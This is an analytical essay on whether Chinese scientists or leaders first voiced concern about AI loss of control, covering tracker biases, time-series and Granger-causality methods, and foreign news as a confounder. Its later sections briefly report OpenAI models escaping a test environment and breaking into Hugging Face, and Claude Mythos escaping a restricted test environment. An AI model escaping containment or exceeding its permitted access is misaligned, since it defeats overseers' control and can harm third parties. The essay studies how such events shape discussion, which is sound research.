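At the end of July 2026, *People's Daily* published an interview with Xue Lan, which the newsletter Pekingnology (2026) translated into English. Xue divided AI risks into misuse, loss of control and effects on society, and called loss of control the most concerning. He said that humanity must keep ultimate control and avoid a stage where AI improves itself without human engineers. He also praised Xi's vision and foresight.

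Xue had signed a warning about losing control of AI in October 2023, nearly three years before the interview, so only the opinion's appearance in the newspaper was new. The interview belongs in a count of articles that followed the speech, but it isn't evidence that Xi changed Xue's mind. Xue also attributed fear of AI getting out of control to Europeans and Americans when he explained why they are gloomier about the technology than the Chinese, which suggests he did not think the speech had made it a popular worry in China.

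Concordia AI reported on 10 September that China's AI regulator had flagged loss-of-control risks, and on 23 September it covered version 3.0 of TC260's framework. These are newsletter dates, so the documents themselves may be slightly older. Both came out about two months after Xi's speech, roughly as long as a bureaucracy might take to respond. But the framework's timing is very weak evidence that the speech influenced it. TC260 had published version 1.0 in September 2024 and version 2.0 in September 2025, so a third version was to be expected in September 2026 whatever Xi said in July. Finding his influence would require comparing versions 2.0 and 3.0 line by line and looking for new passages in his wording.

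*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) contains conflicting accounts from observers at the Shanghai conference of how much had changed. Alvin Wang Graylin found that loss of control was largely absent from the priorities of AI laboratories, which treated safety as a matter of complying with rules. He thought regulators still cared mainly about politically sensitive content. Paul Triolo said thinking about safety had evolved greatly over the previous year, and called Xi's reference to it groundbreaking.

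Graylin and Triolo probably spoke to different people. Graylin relied on laboratory staff and contacts close to the regulators, while much of Triolo's account is about the institutes that test models and study governance. Graylin himself noted that loss of control was gaining attention in some safety institutions. Interest therefore seems likely to have spread among safety institutes but much less among the companies that build the models. Even in the safety community, discussion of other dangers may have grown faster. Tse, who was at the same conference, told Sixth Tone that he had seen more discussion of cybersecurity. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a 2026 report on AI agents that also dealt mostly with near-term problems such as data leaks. Only a few of the report's measures hint at concern about human control.

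### Biases in the collection

Systematic collection started late. Concordia published its first annual report in October 2023, and its database of papers begins in April of that year. Trackers have to cover earlier years retrospectively, and they tend to look at scientists who later became known for their warnings. Official archives of leadership statements cover the whole period. This uneven coverage probably makes experts seem to have spoken later than they did, because nobody has searched the obscure journals of 2017 as carefully. If so, the bias works against Sheehan's account, which makes his early examples more persuasive.

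The pace of collection has also varied. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) covered three months in one issue because its staff had been busy with a summit in France, while in the autumn of 2026 issues came out about every two weeks. A researcher who counted newsletter items by publication date would find a false lull in early 2025 and a false burst in the spring.

Trackers also report striking statements but not when experts stop talking about the risk. Concordia said it chose Zheng's speech and one other exchange from the conference's main forum because the speakers had not been vocal on AI safety before. That is a sensible rule for a newsletter, but a record built from such items will always show the range of speakers widening. By contrast, the number of forums on AI safety and governance at the Shanghai conference barely changed, with Concordia counting fifteen in 2024 and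 sixteen in 2025.

Trackers can disagree about the meaning of a single phrase. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* (2025) counts an essay that repeats the slogan "safe, reliable, and controllable" as a sign of concern about loss of control. Sheehan thinks leaders had for years used the slogan mostly to refer to national security and sovereign control of the technology. Xi first expressed concern about loss of control in 2018 under Concordia's reading, but not until 2023 under Sheehan's. Sheehan's reading seems better, given how old the slogan is.

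The trackers are also not independent of each other. MIRI cites both Carnegie and Concordia, and Singer and colleagues cite Sheehan. Carnegie and Concordia co-hosted a workshop in Shanghai in 2025. Sheehan's evidence that debate accelerated in 2023 includes a full-day safety forum at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence that June, which Concordia co-hosted. One tracker therefore helped create an event that another used as evidence of rising Chinese interest. Prominent scientists did attend the forum, but Sheehan and Concordia are describing the same event. Similarly, the 2021 norms appear in both Sheehan's article and the paper by Singer and colleagues, but they are one piece of evidence.

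### Did the scientists move first?

Judging by the texts found so far, Sheehan has the order right if only sustained warnings of catastrophe count. Gao's paper came before any known leadership statement calling for human control. The evidence that scientists influenced the leadership is weaker. Sheehan writes that the Party and government began to issue clearer statements on AI safety as elite scientists were warning of the risks, and he cites the advisory role of Chinese academics and the shared phrase as support. This makes influence plausible for October 2023, but it explains less about 2024 and after, when the documents often name a leadership text as their starting point.

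A rival view is that advisers say in public only what officials have approved. Singer and colleagues give this some support, noting that university presidents are generally Party officials and that research priorities stay in line with national goals. Yao has received a public letter of praise from Xi, and Fu spent her career in the foreign ministry. If officials told such people what to say, their early warnings would in effect be government warnings.

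But the experts do not seem to be repeating an agreed message. Yao and Gao disagreed about the urgency of the danger at a flagship state event in 2024. Yao and Xue also signed a call for companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, a demand that no known leadership statement repeats. More likely, officials could have stopped these warnings but tolerated them. That would fit nearly every text from 2021 to 2025, but it wouldn't show where the ideas came from. Xue's July 2026 interview is different because the leader had taken a position by then, and Xue praised him for it in the Party's newspaper.

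Xiaomeng Lu's explanation in DigiChina is that official interest grew as Chinese models caught up, which would give the scientists a smaller role. The timing of later events fits this explanation, since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and the Politburo's warning of unprecedented risks and framework 2.0 both followed that year. Singer and colleagues suggest that catching up might matter because leaders may worry more about an accident in a Chinese laboratory than about foreign products that most Chinese people cannot use.

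Her explanation doesn't fit easily with October 2023, when Chinese models were well behind but Xi was already calling for human control in his initiative. It also has to account for the enthusiasm that followed DeepSeek's success. Singer and colleagues describe the policy mood after R1 as centred on economic growth, and CAICT's low ranking came ten months after the model's release. Lu's account and Sheehan's can both be partly right. Scientists may have supplied the wording years in advance, and officials may have used it more once they had powerful models of their own to worry about.

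## Testing which series moved first

The dispute over whether scientists or officials moved first rests on a few dozen notable texts. If someone built the missing weekly series, five standard tests could help date a rise in discussion and compare its timing with that of the leaders' statements. An invented example shows how each test works and how it can go wrong.

Suppose a researcher counts articles on AI loss of control per 1,000 AI articles each week for sixteen weeks, and a leader gives a speech on the subject in week 9. In the eight weeks before the speech, the rate is 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 6, 8 and 10. From week 9 on, it is 20, 14, 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 and 12.

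### Comparing the weeks before and after

The simplest test subtracts one average from the other:

D = mean after − mean before = 13.25 − 5.5 = 7.75

A difference this large would arise by chance less than one time in ten thousand, according to an ordinary t-test. But the comparison assumes that the average would have stayed at 5.5 without the speech, and the share had already been rising for three weeks when the leader spoke. Splitting the series at week 6 instead, when no leader said anything, gives a slightly larger difference of 7.8.

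Interrupted time series analysis replaces the old average with the old trend. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, illustrate it with Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. They extended the earlier trend in hospital admissions for acute heart problems and found that admissions after the ban were about 11% below it. The formula is:

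Yₜ = β₀ + β₁T + β₂Xₜ + β₃(T − T₀)Xₜ

Yₜ is the share in week *t*, T is the number of weeks elapsed, and T₀ is the week of the speech. Xₜ is 0 before the speech and 1 from then on. β₀ is the starting level, β₁ the trend before the speech, β₂ the jump at the speech and β₃ the change in trend after it. The 2016 article left T₀ out of the formula, an error Lopez Bernal and colleagues corrected four years later. In the invented series, the corrected formula gives a jump of 6.9. The original would give 21.2, which is more than the share in any week.

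Even the corrected formula fits these numbers badly, because it draws one straight line through five flat weeks and three rising ones. Extending only the recent rise, of 2 a week, gives this:

| Week | 9 (speech) | 10 | 11 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed share | 20 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Recent trend extended | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 26 |
| Excess | 8 | 0 | −4 | −6 | −14 |

On this reading, the speech added 8 articles per 1,000 for one week and nothing after that. The rise would probably have levelled off anyway, as interest in a news story usually does, so the growing shortfall doesn't mean that the speech silenced people. If the rise would have stopped at 10, the speech added 10 in its first week, 4 in the second and 2 in each later week. The series alone isn't enough to tell which reading is right, because that depends on what would have happened without the speech.

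Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise researchers to decide before looking at the data what kind of effect they expect, such as a temporary jump, a lasting one or a change of slope. Researchers who pick the best-fitting shape afterwards are more likely to mistake a random fluctuation for an effect.

### Searching for the break

Change-point detection does not need the date of the speech at all. In its simplest form, the researcher tries every week *k* as the start of a new level and chooses the one that leaves the least unexplained variation:

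S(*k*) = Σ(Yₜ − mean before *k*)² + Σ(Yₜ − mean from *k* on)²

The first sum covers the weeks before *k* and the second covers the rest. For the invented series, S is 93.5 if the new level starts in the week of the speech and 79.7 if it starts a week earlier. The best single break is therefore week 8, when nothing in particular happened. The method assumes a sudden step, so if the series rises gradually, it places the break somewhere along the rise.

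Searching for a bend works better here than searching for a step. Over the eight weeks before the speech, a line that is flat until week 5 and then climbs by 2 a week fits perfectly, and the first higher value comes in week 6. Real data are noisier, and the best-fitting break may fit only slightly better than breaks at nearby dates. The procedure also returns a best date when nothing in the series changed, so the researcher has to check whether a line with no break would fit almost as well.

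### Comparing two series

Cross-correlation moves one series forwards or backwards and measures how well the two then match. At a lag of *k* weeks:

rₖ = Σ(xₜ₋ₖ − x̄)(yₜ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xₜ − x̄)² × Σ(yₜ − ȳ)²]

A peak at a positive *k* means that *x* moved first. If *x* is 1 in the week of the speech and 0 in all other weeks, the correlation is 0.60 with no lag, 0.24 when discussion comes a week after the speech, and 0.04 when it comes a week before. This looks like an immediate response to the leader, even though discussion had already been growing for three weeks. With only one speech, the correlations are little more than a rescaled copy of the discussion series.

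Testing which series moved first is more useful when both are continuous, such as the keyword shares of *People's Daily* and a group of WeChat accounts. But if both have been rising for years, they will correlate strongly at almost any lag. A common remedy is to compare changes instead of levels. *Framing and Agenda-setting in Russian News* (2018), which tested whether movements in Russia's stock market preceded news coverage of the United States, used percentage changes for this reason. For a rare subject, simple differences are safer than percentages, because a rise from one article to two counts as 100%, and the percentage change after a week with no articles can't be calculated.

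The hardest of the five tests is Granger causality, which asks whether the past of one series improves the forecast of another. The researcher first predicts *y* from its own past and then adds the past of *x*:

yₜ = a + Σ bᵢyₜ₋ᵢ + Σ cᵢxₜ₋ᵢ + eₜ

Each sum runs over *p* lags, and eₜ is the part of *y* that the model fails to predict. If every *c* is zero, *x* does not help. The usual test compares the squared errors of the two forecasts:

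F = [(SSR without *x* − SSR with *x*) / *p*] / [SSR with *x* / (*n* − 2*p* − 1)]

SSR is the sum of squared errors, and *n* is the number of weeks the model predicts. A large F means that *x* "Granger-causes" *y*. The researcher then swaps the series and tests the other direction. Despite the word "causes", the test can show only that one series helps to predict another.

For the invented series with a lag of one week, the coefficient on the speech is about −6.4, as if the speech had reduced discussion. The standard test uses only earlier weeks as predictors, so the coefficient reflects the fall from 20 to 14 in the week after the speech but not the jump in the week of the speech itself. F is about 2.8, which is not significant. Reporting this result as "no evidence that the speech affected discussion" would be misleading, because a weekly lag can't capture a response within the same week.

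The test also assumes that the series are stationary, meaning that their average and variability do not change over time, and that no hidden third factor drives both. According to *A new Granger causality measure for eliminating the confounding influence* (2019), if a hidden factor does drive both series, the ordinary test becomes certain to report a false direction as the sample grows. The paper's proposed measure avoids this error but is worse at finding real effects.

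According to *Testing Granger Non-Causality in Panels with Cross-Sectional Dependencies* (2022), a hidden factor can produce a false one-way lead only if it reaches the apparent follower later than the apparent leader. Chinese politics fits this condition well because scientists react to outside events much faster than the Politburo does, so they would seem to "Granger-cause" its statements. Adding foreign news to the model would help only with events the researcher thought to include.

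### How the four explanations read the example

The licence explanation fits the jump from 10 to 20 articles in week 9 and the later level of 12, three times the original. It doesn't easily explain the rise in weeks 6 to 8, before the speech. That rise might come from officials who had heard the speech was coming, but then the speech's public date is the wrong starting point. If the licence explanation is right, most of the extra articles from week 9 on should quote the leader, and many should come from people who had never written on the subject.

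Those three weeks are the main evidence for the groundwork explanation, because they look like Party media preparing readers. That reading would fail if the additional articles were in commercial outlets while coverage in *People's Daily* stayed flat.

The shared-event reading also starts with week 6, but explains the rise by an event at that time, such as the release of a powerful foreign model. The leader's speech would be a slower response to the same event, and the spike in week 9 would be mostly commentary. A similar rise from week 6 in another country's press would support this reading, since *People's Daily* was not preparing that country's readers for the speech.

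Persuasion is the explanation these numbers support least. Three weeks is probably too short for experts to change a leader's mind and for officials to draft, approve and announce a speech. Anyone defending this explanation would have to argue that experts persuaded leaders long before, during the quiet weeks when the share was 4 per 1,000 or even earlier. But the share would be the same whether or not leaders were reading those few articles.

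All four readings are compatible with the sixteen totals. To tell the readings apart, the researcher has to split the articles by author, by outlet and by whether they quote the leader.

### Granger tests on Chinese media

Communication researchers have often applied Granger tests to Chinese media, but there appears to be no such study of AI loss of control. The largest study discussed here, *Intermedia Agenda Setting amid the Pandemic* (Wang and Shi, 2022), covers 350,059 Weibo posts about COVID-19 from 3,883 news sources, dated from 31 December 2019 to 16 April 2020. About two thirds of the sources were official media, including provincial and city newspapers, and the rest were commercial. The team sorted 10,000 posts into eight topics by hand, trained a program to sort the others, and ran Granger tests with a lag of 24 hours.

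The series for one topic, social assistance, was not stationary, which left seven topics to test. On three of them (treating patients, returning to work, and propaganda and mobilisation), each type of media helped to predict the other. Commercial media led official media on methods of preventing infection. The test found no lead in either direction on the remaining three.

That result is striking in a country where commercial sites have no legal right to do their own reporting on such events. But Wang and Shi caution that the test shows the order of events, not real causality. When they tested whether coverage predicted the number of confirmed cases, for example, the strongest predictor was official media's posts on social assistance, meaning donations and requests for help. They suggest that coverage may change people's behaviour and so affect the spread of disease. It seems more likely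 that people needed help some days before the authorities confirmed and counted their infections. Similarly, an article that appears before a speech may show only that its author expected the speech.

*Agenda Setting between the Public and Government on Weibo* (Yu, 2023) examines the Shanghai lockdown of 2022, when people had more reason to argue with officials. It compares 900 posts by the city government with 817 by members of the public over 82 days, using eleven topics and a lag of one day. The city's posts led the public's on government policy, and each led the other on the economy. There was no significant effect in either direction on the other nine topics.

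The city government therefore led more often than it followed, but most of the time the two sides do not seem to have responded to each other. The data are thin, since each topic came up at most ten times a day on either side, and usually fewer than four. Yu also sampled ten public posts a day, so the study can show what people were talking about but not whether they were talking more. The text and the table give different F values for the policy result (6.13 and 5.65), but both are significant.

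The third study, *Unpacking the nuances of agenda-setting in the online media environment* (2024), followed economic news events in China and found that an agenda took about four hours on average to pass between media and internet users. A few popular outlets acted as gatekeepers, but popular outlets can be official or commercial, so this finding does not establish whether Party media led the exchange. *Road to the White House* (2020) found a similar speed in American coverage of presidential primaries. When news or Twitter set off a spike in the other, it usually did so within the first few hours.

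Other studies disagree about official media:

- *Setting the agenda on air pollution*, a dissertation on the years 2011 to 2015, found that *People's Daily* set the agenda for local and commercial outlets, while ordinary Weibo users went their own way.
- Wang (2016), in *Who sets the news agenda on "Chinese Twitter"?*, found effects only between opinion leaders and commercial media, and none involving official media.
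- *The Internet and Agenda Setting in China* found that the government sometimes set the online agenda but that online opinion did not set the government's.

The results probably disagree partly because the subjects differ. Air pollution was a long-running policy problem on which the Party changed its line, while the pandemic was a fast-moving emergency. AI loss of control seems closer to air pollution. If so, *People's Daily* is more likely to have led the discussion than Wang and Shi's result suggests, but this is a guess based on one dissertation.

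These studies all test whether outlets or users react to each other within hours or days, so they are a poor guide to slower influence. In the best case for persuasion, a phrase appeared in Xi's initiative 25 months after an expert committee used it. To cover that gap, a weekly Granger test would need about 108 lags of each series, or 216 coefficients, and there have been fewer than 500 weeks since 2018. Drafts and interviews are better evidence of influence this slow than any of the five tests.

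### What monthly data hide

Monthly counts cannot show whether a Party newspaper published first and WeChat accounts followed that afternoon, or the other way round, because the article and the posts would fall in the same month.

Monthly averaging can also hide longer leads. Suppose the speech falls in a four-week month that runs from week 6 to week 9 of the invented series. The monthly average is then 4 before that month, 11 during it and 12.5 in the next. The rise began three weeks before the speech, but in the monthly data it seems to begin in the same month, and a reader who knew the date of the speech would naturally credit the leader.

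Coarse data can also produce false leads. *Validity of time reversal for testing Granger causality* (2015) describes simulations in which one series led the other, but averaging the data over longer intervals could make the standard test also report a lead in the opposite direction. Comparing the strength of the two directions, instead of testing each alone, gave no false leads. *On the Three Demons in Causality in Finance* (2024) lists time resolution as one of its three "demons" for similar reasons.

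Even a one-day interval may be too long to show which series moved first. Shi and Wang (2023) studied WeChat, where news can spread in minutes. In *Examining the Intermedia Agenda Setting Effects amid the Changsheng Vaccine Crisis*, they attribute some of the apparent two-way influence to their daily interval. The same could be true of their pandemic study, in which official media might have led in the morning and followed in the evening.

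*Explicating the Time Factor in Media Agenda-Setting Research* (2026) points out that many studies still take their time lags from decade-old guidelines instead of testing them. For AI loss of control, a sensible compromise is to test weekly totals and then read the articles day by day around each speech.

### Few speeches and small counts

There are eleven candidate leadership statements in about 400 weeks, only three of which name loss of control. These are too few to estimate how leaders respond to discussion, especially as they range from a Party decision to an answer at Davos. It is better to treat each statement as a separate dated event than to model the statements as a weekly series.

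Discussion may also be too rare to measure week by week. People's Daily Online published about 450 AI articles a month in the years that Zhu and Zhong studied. If 4 in 1,000 discussed loss of control, one would appear every two or three weeks, so most weekly counts would be zero, unlike those in the example.

Even with 1,000 AI articles a week, a count of 4 would typically vary by about 2 by chance, so nobody could tell from week 6 that a rise had begun. With 10,000 AI articles a week, a move from 40 to 60 would stand out. This favours using a large collection of WeChat accounts for the statistics and reading a small set of *People's Daily* articles in full.

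### Meetings known in advance

An interrupted time series needs a clear dividing point between before and after, which Xi's Shanghai speech doesn't provide. Xinhua's *Xi to attend opening ceremony of 2026 World AI Conference* (2026) announced it on the afternoon of Monday 13 July, four days ahead. A longer version on a provincial news site cites a foreign ministry spokesman as saying that Xi would set out China's positions on AI development and governance. An editor who read this could have commissioned an article on AI risk for that week without having seen the speech. In weekly data, the announcement, any such article and the speech would all fall in the same week.

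The timing of Xi's statement is unclear even within a single day. Xinhua's *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (2026), a short English report, appeared at 12:22 on 17 July and did not mention loss of control. The English full text of the speech followed at 17:40. This gap of more than five hours exceeds the average time it took an agenda to pass between Chinese media and users, so researchers using hourly data would have to choose which publication to treat as the time of the statement.

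Staff at some outlets know far more than the public announcement reveals. In *The decade-long growth of government-authored news media in China under Xi Jinping*, Waight, Yuan and colleagues matched leaked propaganda directives to millions of newspaper articles to find "scripted" ones, which newspapers reprint with light changes on the government's instructions. *Speaking with One Voice*, a summary of their results by SCCEI, a Stanford University research centre, reports that 80% of Party newspapers carry scripted articles almost daily. During sensitive political events, more than half of all articles are scripted. About a tenth of the homepage articles on Sina, a commercial portal, were also scripted between 2012 and 2019.

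When several outlets print a script from the same hidden directive, a Granger test is misleading because whichever outlet prints it first appears to lead the others.

The opposite error can also occur. In the vaccine scandal, Shi and Wang noticed that bloggers sometimes forwarded a government announcement before traditional media did. Because the study left out government accounts, part of the lead it measured for bloggers was actually the government's. Grouping near-identical articles corrects most of this error if the researcher also collects posts from the government's own accounts.

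### Many terms and dates

With five search terms, three starting dates and two platforms, a researcher has 30 possible tests. If nothing at all had happened and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% level would be:

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

The real figure would be lower because the search terms are related, but it would still be high. A paper that reported only the successful combination would look convincing.

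The vaccine study has this problem, although Shi and Wang report every test. They examined 95,163 WeChat articles from 27 days in 2018 and ran 46 tests, one in each direction for 23 topics. Five were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about two. A strict correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, and only the two largest F values, 60.0 and 30.6, would clearly pass it. Traditional media led on one of these topics, official answers to questions about the vaccines, and bloggers led on the other, the background to the fraud. The conclusion that influence ran both ways still holds, but it rests on one topic in each direction instead of two in one and three in the other.

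*Triggered* (2026), a study of how news events affect extremist communities online, applies such a correction and then checks for patterns the model leaves unexplained. If these patterns run in both directions, a shared shock may have moved both series, and the order in which they moved is no longer reliable. Studies of Chinese media would benefit from the same two steps.

### A design fixed in advance

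The best protection is preregistration, which means publishing a dated plan before running the tests. For this question, the plan would have to specify five things.

The main measure should be the share of AI articles that treat loss of control as a real possibility, whatever words they use. The term 失控 and the phrase about human control can serve as secondary measures. The researcher should develop the word list and the coders' instructions from a sample of articles that the tests leave out.

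The main dates would be 18 October 2023 and 17 July 2026, with the Third Plenum of July 2024 as a separate test for officials. For 2026, the "before" period should end on 30 May, the day before state media announced the publication of Xi's January speech. The model should treat the seven weeks from then until Shanghai on 17 July as a separate phase, because they contain too many leadership statements to count as either before or after.

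The plan should name the accounts and sort them into Party media, commercial media, government bodies, government advisers and other experts.

**Placebo dates** are weeks in which no leader spoke about AI. The researcher runs the same test on each of them and calculates:

p = (1 + placebo weeks with an effect at least as large) / (1 + all placebo weeks)

If 3 of 99 placebo weeks show an effect as large as the speech's, p is 4 in 100, counting the speech's own week. The invented series has only fifteen other weeks, so its p can't fall below 1 in 16. A separate comparison with earlier World AI Conferences would show how AI coverage changes every July. They aren't perfect placebos, since Li Qiang called for human control at the 2025 conference.

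Comparison topics should be ones that the same journalists cover but that did not feature in the speech. AI and copyright is one possibility. If copyright's share of AI coverage rose as much as loss of control's in the week of Xi's keynote, the conference would explain the increase in loss-of-control coverage better than anything he said about risk.

The plan must also state which results would support each explanation. For example, results might count as evidence of groundwork only if discussion in Party media rises above its earlier trend in the four weeks before a speech, discussion among experts and in commercial media does not, and the rise in Party media is larger than in 95% of placebo periods. If discussion rose in Party media and among experts at the same time, the researcher would have to report that the test had failed to distinguish groundwork from a response to a shared event.

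Anyone who writes a plan now is writing it after the speeches and already knows roughly when interest grew. The plan would still keep the researcher from trying 30 combinations and keeping one. The researcher could run a cleaner test next July, if the World AI Conference takes place as usual, by publishing the terms, outlets and expected results before anyone knows what a leader will say there.

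## Foreign news as a rival explanation

Even a test planned in advance could mistake the effect of foreign news for the effect of Xi's Shanghai speech. Four days after the speech, the American developer OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chinese sites reported this under headlines containing 失控 ("loss of control"), so a count of that word would probably have jumped in late July 2026 even if Xi had not spoken.

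### How quickly foreign material arrives

OpenAI made its statement on 21 July, American time. PYMNTS, an American business site, published *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) at 8:08 a.m. on 22 July, Beijing time. The Chinese portal Sina published *OpenAI模型测试出现失控，入侵Hugging Face基础设施* (2026), with 失控 in the headline, 45 minutes later. On 23 July Sina carried an item from the state broadcaster's finance channel, *OpenAI突发！大模型失控，出现入侵事件* (2026), which also used 失控 and credited Reuters. By 24 July Science and Technology Daily, a state newspaper, had interviewed Chinese experts for Cui's *热点回应丨OpenAI模型失控，中国开源模型“救场”* (2026).

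Long Western essays reach Chinese readers almost as fast. Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, collected 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed four Western essays about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) reports that AI Era, a WeChat account with millions of followers, summarised one of them, by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, the day after it came out.

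| Essay | Subject | Chinese articles | Likely total readership |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness" | Keeping America ahead with a Manhattan Project for AI | 13 | Hundreds of thousands |
| "Superintelligence Strategy" | States deterring each other from building superintelligence | 6 | Hundreds of thousands |
| "AI 2027" | A race between the United States and China | More than 20 | Over 1 million |
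| "The Adolescence of Technology" (Amodei) | The main risks of powerful AI and defences against them | More than 20 | Over 1 million |

Duff classed 85% of the sources as neutral, meaning that they took no position on what the essay argued. A faithful summary of Amodei's fears presents the idea of losing control to Chinese readers, but it doesn't show that its writer shares those fears. Counts of risk discussion therefore need a separate category for such articles.

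Only 43% of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, although all four essays are largely about it. The figure was 60% for "AI 2027" and 18% for Amodei's essay. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial site, translated nearly all of Amodei's text but dropped the paragraph in which he singles out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. Duff thinks writers and editors mostly made these cuts themselves, because the originals are freely accessible in China. The cuts removed material about China but kept the warnings about AI, which suggests that commercial outlets did not think they needed a leader's permission to print those warnings.

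State-affiliated outlets took almost no part in the discussion. The Paper, a state-owned news site, picked up two of the essays, and a state-backed think tank discussed a third. Duff published in May 2026, before *Qiushi* printed Xi's remark on loss of control, so the discussion he describes had grown large without help from Party media or any public statement by Xi that used the term.

Duff started from four Western essays, so every source he found has a foreign origin, and he can't say what share of all Chinese discussion has one. He also takes the larger number of articles about the later essays as a sign of growing Chinese interest. That seems doubtful, because "Superintelligence Strategy" and "AI 2027" came out about a month apart in spring 2025, and one drew six articles while the other drew more than twenty. "Situational Awareness" had a second wave of coverage a year after publication,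 when its author's hedge fund did well. A researcher could easily mistake that wave for renewed worry about AI.

### One wrong number in several articles

A separate study, *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, examined nine Chinese items on "AI 2027" in detail, most of them published in the first four days after the report's release. AI Era published its article on 4 April 2025, less than a day after the release. Sina Finance and The Paper then carried the same article. The Paper is state-affiliated, and such outlets rarely picked up the report, but in this case it was reposting from a commercial account.

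AI Era's headline gave the report's length as 76 pages, but the report has 71. Several of the other items also gave 76, and they tended to pick out the same milestones. Writers working independently would rarely make the same counting error, so unless an early version of the file had 76 pages, these writers probably copied from one another or from a common source, even though most of them also linked to the English original.

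Grouping near-identical articles, the usual way to handle reposts, would not catch this, because the writers used their own words. Nine such articles can suggest that nine writers noticed a foreign report independently, when perhaps two or three did and the rest learned of it from them. Shared mistakes can help researchers trace these links. If a Chinese summary of a future report misquotes a number or a name, they can follow the error from one account to the next and see which outlets draw on which.

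Many of the nine items had few readers, even though they appeared quickly. The only full Chinese translation had 105 views. The exception was a thread on the question-and-answer site Zhihu, which had about 155,000 views.

Interest in foreign material about AI does not necessarily mean interest in warnings about it. Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* describes a Chinese guide to AI with more than 2 million visitors. Six of its seven "must-read" introductions are translations from English, and it recommends 129 foreign sources of information. By Qian's count, only three of the 129 focus explicitly on AGI. Most of the rest are about companies and investment. An index of foreign news should therefore count stories about losing control of AI and exclude the far more numerous stories about AI products and share prices.

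The reaction to Claude Mythos Preview shows how much this matters. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from the public because of its skill at hacking. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* translates Chinese commentary from as early as the next day. The commentators discussed cyberattacks, Anthropic's pricing and the exclusion of Chinese companies from the group that received access. According to the same article, Mythos had also escaped a restricted test environment, which is closely related to loss of control, but the translated reactions hardly mention it.

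### Foreign events close to leadership statements

Foreign events fall near most of the important Chinese dates.

| Foreign event | Date | Chinese statement nearby | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | Politburo mentions AI risks, 28 April 2023 | Event, by five months |
| AI Safety Summit at Bletchley, Britain | 1–2 November 2023 | Xi's initiative, 18 October 2023 | Statement, by two weeks |
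| "AI 2027" | 3 April 2025 | Politburo study session, 25 April 2025 | Event, by three weeks |
| Amodei's essay | January 2026 | Xi's closed speech, 30 January 2026 | Same month |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | Xi's Shanghai keynote, 17 July 2026 | Event, by 14 weeks |
| President Trump's visit to Beijing | Mid-May 2026 | Xi's Shanghai keynote | Event, by two months |
| OpenAI's disclosure | 21 July 2026 | Xi's Shanghai keynote | Statement, by four days |
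| Warnings by Anthropic researchers | 8 September 2026 | State security minister's essay, 13 September 2026 | Event, by five days |

Something happens in AI nearly every month, so a table like this is easy to fill and closeness in time is weak evidence. Some of these pairs are much more plausible than others.

ChatGPT is the most plausible foreign explanation, because five months is long enough for both leaders and experts to react. It cannot explain the ethics norms or the paper on catastrophic risk from 2021. But Sheehan points out that the paper's argument was already familiar in the international research community, so the paper also had foreign roots.

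The Bletchley summit came after Xi's initiative, but Britain had announced it in June 2023, so Chinese officials could have drafted the initiative with the summit in mind. At the summit, China joined twenty-eight other parties in signing a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Sheehan cautions that China had other reasons to sign, including a fear of being excluded from international rule-making. If that fear also lay behind the initiative, Xi's phrase about human control was partly an attempt to gain a role in making those rules.

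The Bletchley summit also complicates the evidence from that winter that Xi's initiative gave people licence to discuss loss of control. Gao Wen's articles in Party newspapers and the state think tank's paper on catastrophic loss of control all date from November and December 2023. They came soon after both Xi's initiative and the summit, where a Chinese vice-minister had discussed the same risks with foreign governments. Their timing alone can't show which of the two made the subject acceptable to discuss.

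The two essays in the table probably had little effect on the leadership statements listed beside them. If a Politburo study session takes months to prepare, an essay published days or weeks beforehand comes too late to change much. Both essays could still have affected what Chinese newspapers and bloggers wrote around those sessions, which is what a researcher would be counting.

Several causes overlap before the July 2026 speech. Ng and Chan (2026), in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, report that China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on AI after Trump's visit. Experts responded to this diplomacy too. A June report from Tsinghua's CISS, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), opens with the two presidents' meeting. In the same month as the visit, Chinese regulators issued guidelines on AI agents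 that list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, according to a Reuters report on AsiaOne. The guidelines came a few weeks after Mythos and about four months after Xi's closed January speech, and their timing doesn't show which of the two prompted them.

Stan (2026) writes in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* that Beijing privately fears the model. If so, leaders were reacting to foreign news as well as the press. But the article dates from 4 August, so it is poor evidence of what anyone in Beijing felt while Xi's speech was being prepared.

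### The alarm of September 2026

The September case has the tightest timing and shows why a text's content matters more than its date. On 8 September the American outlet Axios reported warnings by three Anthropic researchers that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) found the story in a Global Times report that Guangming Online carried on the morning of 10 September, under a headline about AI getting out of control (AI若失控). Both Chinese outlets are state-affiliated. On 12 September Amodei called for slower development. Two days later the Chinese foreign ministry objected to his remarks about China, according to *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026).

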